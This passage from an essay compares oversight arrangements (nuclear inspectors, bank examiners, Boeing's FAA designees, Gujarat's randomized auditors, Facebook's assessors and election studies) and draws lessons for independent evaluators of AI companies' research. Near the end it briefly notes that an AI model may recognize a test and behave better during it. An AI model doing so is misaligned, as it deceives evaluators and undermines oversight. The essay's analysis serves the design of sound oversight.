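Even so, inspectors missed one of the most serious problems in the history of US nuclear power. On March 5, 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio happened to find a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* gives the cavity's surface area as roughly 20 to 30 square inches. Leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water, and engineers had not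 designed it to do so.

The inspectors had already come across signs of the leak. Congress's audit agency printed a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid that a resident inspector had been able to see during refueling in 2000 (GAO 2004). Inspectors also knew that boric acid was clogging air filters in the plant, but nobody at the NRC recognized how serious the signs were.

One reason is that the experts had already decided that serious damage from corrosion was unlikely. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that staff would notice a leak long before it did much damage, and the NRC agreed. An inspector who believed this could easily mistake the rust for a cleaning problem.

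The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its employees had made about the condition of the lid and earlier inspections. And the NRC missed a chance to find the cavity sooner. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection, but the agency let the plant run until February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, criticized the agency for dropping the order.

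Sending the photograph to a corrosion specialist with the authority to stop the reactor would have helped more than giving the resident inspectors more access, which probably would have made little difference. Embedded evaluators could have the same problem if they notice something odd in an agent's logs but nobody on their small team knows what it means.

After the failure, an internal task force at the NRC made 51 recommendations, and the agency's senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency monitored the plant's management for years and reviewed 20 assessments by outside organizations. It was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the incident.

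It is hard to say how well resident inspectors work in general, because every operating plant has them and there are no similar plants without inspectors for comparison. One near-disaster shows that inspectors can miss a serious problem, but it doesn't show how many serious problems they have prevented.

### Bank examiners who didn't want to confront the bank

The Federal Reserve's examiners can demand almost any record from a bank they supervise, and some had offices inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wanted to know what its supervisors had missed. Beim, a finance professor and former banker, told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, Bill Dudley, called him in the spring of 2009 to ask for a study (Beim, 2014).

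Beim's team found that examiners often noticed problems but didn't push banks to fix them. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes the study's finding that many "have been reluctant to press changes on the supervised banks". Some interviewees put this down to a lack of seniority or training. Examiners also said how much they needed their managers' support when a bank complained about them, and how demoralizing it was not to get it.

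Bank examiners also relied on bankers for information. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners believed that good relationships and a "non-confrontational style" helped them do their jobs. There is some basis for this, since a banker who likes an examiner may explain a complicated trade that is unclear from the records alone. But an examiner who avoids every confrontation can't make much use of that explanation.

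One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to take the quotation out, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim recommended hiring people who would ask awkward questions. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs from inside the bank, and fired her after seven months. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in which supervisors worried about how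 to raise concerns without upsetting the bank.

A U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the matter that November. One witness, Hockett (2014), a law professor who had recently worked in the New York Fed's legal department, linked the recordings to possible failures to carry out the recommendations made after the crisis.

Beim's interviews took place just after a disaster, when people were looking for mistakes, and Segarra's recordings cover one examiner's dealings with a few colleagues. Neither shows whether banks would have behaved worse without examiners.

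*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a group of savings and loan associations that were supervised much less for a while, for reasons unrelated to their own behavior. In 1983 the office that supervised them moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its staff didn't move with it. The associations took more risks than similar institutions elsewhere, and their failures became more common and more expensive. The oil bust of 1986 hit the same region, which makes the later failures harder to interpret.

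*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares equally large banks that get different amounts of supervision. Supervisors focus most on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more supervision than a bank of the same size that ranks lower in another district. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

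Bank examiners can therefore do a lot of good even when they are too deferential. Both studies measured the amount of supervision, so neither tested whether it matters if examiners work inside the bank. But they are a good reason not to dismiss evaluators at AI companies merely because the evaluators might get too friendly with the staff.

### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's plane

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to do much of this work on its behalf. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them. The FAA still decides whether the plane may fly.

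The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Both planes had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so when that sensor failed, the software kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

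The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the crashes found that Boeing had known about part of the danger. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this test, and none told the FAA.

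The representatives may have had reason to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as a safety-critical system. Good Morning America quotes the committee's view that this kept information from pilots and helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny. The FAA could have asked more questions, but most of what it knew about the software came from Boeing. Even when FAA specialists objected, their managers sometimes overruled them, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

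Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes that the report came from the committee's Democratic majority. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, rejected the idea that the whole system was broken, and he had a point. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and people who build a plane know things about it that no visiting inspector would. The arrangement works as long as those employees pass on bad news, but at Boeing, speaking up was riskiest for the people who had the most to tell the FAA.

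In late 2020 Congress passed a law to reform the program. The House Transportation Committee (2021) described the law as a response to problems of culture and structure. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' representatives individually, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with their work. Safety staff at AI companies are in a similar position to these representatives when they assess a model their employer wants to use, but they have no official duty to anyone outside the company.

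### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its license for filing false reports.

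But the plants chose and paid their auditors, so a plant that wanted a clean report could look for an auditor willing to give one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution control board to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Roughly half, chosen at random, got a package of four changes:

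- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, about $900, from a pool of money that the researchers had raised.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
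- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The changes support one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep getting work, whoever paid the fee. If nobody repeated the readings, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With repeat checks, an auditor who falsified ten readings would face an 89% chance that at least one would be checked, assuming the checks were independent.

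Under the old system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. For soot and dust from boilers, for example, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers' repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for most plants, which showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

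Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine different pollutants. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment. This is a large drop compared with the legal limit of 30, but many plants started far above the limit.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports gave only the worst polluters much reason to worry about the regulator's response. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

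The size of the effect is also uncertain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated fall shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations. The estimated fall in false reports isn't sensitive to extreme readings in this way.

Because each plant got the whole package, nobody can tell exactly how much each part contributed. Paying auditors for accuracy may have helped, since they reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

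A related experiment tested more frequent inspections by the regulator itself. According to a project summary on Grantome, these achieved much less for the money because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. A regulator that already punishes serious violations may do better by spending money on making existing reports more truthful than on more inspections.

Gujarat adopted part of the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state has required random assignment of auditors since 2015, and 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, says the state's revised rules cited the experiment's findings. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Another clause lets auditors take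 on work "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company), and it isn't clear how this fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes the rules for unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency.

In the Gujarat experiment, rules that were strict on paper, including a time limit on each client and the threat of losing a license, didn't keep auditors honest while their clients chose and paid them. AI companies currently choose their evaluators too, and some pay them. The experiment doesn't prove that this corrupts AI evaluators, since reputation may matter more to METR than it did to a little-known audit firm.

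### Facebook's privacy assessors

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessor to review Facebook's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, though the FTC could reject its choice.

PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed data on Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The data covered up to 87 million people. In 2018, journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee revealed how serious this was.

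The assessor mainly checked whether Facebook operated the controls it said it had, and relied heavily on assertions by Facebook's managers. This kind of check can establish that a company follows its procedures, but it is a poor way to find out whether the procedures protect anyone. The public saw only redacted versions of the assessments, so other experts had little chance to notice this weakness.

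In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order on Facebook. The assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's statements. The order forbids Facebook to mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove an assessor who does poor work. By this standard, METR's checklist of assumptions is a useful start to a review, but an evaluator would also have to test some of the company's answers. OpenAI's attestations would need similar checks.

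### Independence by permission

Facebook also let in outsiders voluntarily. Before the 2020 US election, it agreed to work with academics to study how its platforms affect politics. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in journals that anyone could read. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment publicly.

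The terms were more generous than those in many evaluators' contracts with AI companies. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, could refuse a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it couldn't censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academics had the final say over the text. Meta covered the costs of the research, but the academics took no money from it, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

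Wagner spent more than 500 hours watching the researchers' meetings. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he stood by his conclusion that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, and that the academics could not have done them any other way. But he didn't think other companies should copy the project, because it had "independence by permission from Meta".

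Wagner worried most about what the academics couldn't see. They could check the code and watch Meta's staff run an analysis on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused the academics' request for data on who was connected to whom, but after a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used such data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta had been holding back.

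Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers suggested starting with the experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook, which they expected to show only small effects. There was an innocent reason to start with these, since they were also the quickest to finish. But Wagner pointed out in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that a cynic could say Meta wanted the first headlines to suggest it needed no new regulation.

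The biggest problem emerged after publication. In one experiment, the researchers gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left others on Facebook's normal algorithm. Users on the normal algorithm saw a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content. Readers could reasonably conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

But the algorithm wasn't normal at the time. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The published study of the experiment didn't report these changes. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Much of the difference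 between the two feeds may therefore have come from temporary measures.

This estimate is imprecise, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and didn't cover exactly the same dates. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the research, and it had an obvious reason to fight misinformation during an election. But the case shows how a company can change the result of a careful study without touching the text or the data. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, but that didn't prevent this because Meta hadn't registered what it would do.

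The same thing could happen in a study of research automation. If a company gave its agents more computing power halfway through, or changed how it counts the tasks they lead, an evaluator might mistake the effect for a change in the agents' abilities. Evaluators should ask for a dated list of changes to the company's models, tools and measurements, and check it against the software's logs.

In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) explain that social media researchers are unusually dependent on the companies they study. Researchers can study food or medicine without the manufacturer's help, but only the platform has the data on what its users see. AI companies have at least as much control over evidence of their own research. The European Union now requires large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, but Heiss and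 Freiling cite early findings that many platforms interpret the law narrowly and delay or reject applications without a clear explanation.

### How the arrangements compare with AI research

| Arrangement | Presence | Who pays | Power to compel | Right to publish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | Full time at every plant | The government, through fees on plant owners | Yes, including shutting down a reactor | The NRC publishes most inspection reports | Missed years of corrosion at Davis-Besse; overall effect unknown |
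| Bank examiners | Often full time inside the largest banks | The regulator | Yes | No, findings are mostly confidential | Too deferential before 2008, but closer supervision reduces risk-taking |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Permanent Boeing staff | Boeing | The FAA can refuse to approve a plane | No | Didn't pass on warnings about the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes |
| Gujarat's auditors under the new system | Three visits a year | A central pool | The regulator can close a plant | No, reports go to the plant and the regulator | 80% fewer false reports, and less pollution |
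| Facebook's privacy assessor, 2012 to 2019 | A review every two years | Facebook | The FTC can enforce the settlement in court | Only redacted versions became public | Approved Facebook's controls despite the Cambridge Analytica affair |
| Meta's election studies | Regular meetings, but no raw data | Meta paid for the research but not the academics | No | Yes | Rigorous studies, but one didn't account for 63 changes to Facebook's algorithm |

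Some lessons from these industries are hard to apply to AI research. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, and two competent engineers with the same equipment would get roughly the same reading. An auditor whose numbers were far off was probably careless or dishonest. Nobody has a comparable standard for research automation. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on the choice of method, so a second evaluator could honestly get a very different answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy would make little sense if nobody knew the right answer.

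Repeat checks could still work for narrower facts. A second evaluator could count how many code changes in a random sample had a human reviewer, or check whether agents had permission to start a training run. If the two evaluators disagreed, one of them would have made a mistake.

AI research also changes much faster than reactors or factories do. The hole at Davis-Besse grew over several years, which gave inspectors many chances to notice it, and a textile plant's boiler is usually much the same two weeks after an audit. An AI company may replace its main research model within months, so a review every two years, like Facebook's, would miss several generations of models. But a company can save a copy of a model and a complete log of what its agents did. Unlike an auditor who wants to measure wastewater discharged last spring, an evaluator could still test last spring's model, provided the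 company kept the model and the logs and allowed access to them.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. Only a handful of organizations can evaluate a leading AI company, and some have ties to its competitors. If only two were qualified to examine a company's research, choosing between them at random would prevent the company from rejecting the stricter one, but the company would still have a good chance of guessing which one would come.

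Industrial plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI model may similarly recognize a test and behave better while it lasts. Unannounced checks help in both cases. But a model, unlike a plant, may recognize a test without advance notice, so evaluators would also have to examine records of its ordinary work.

The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because honest reports could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. An honest report on an AI company's research currently has no such consequence.
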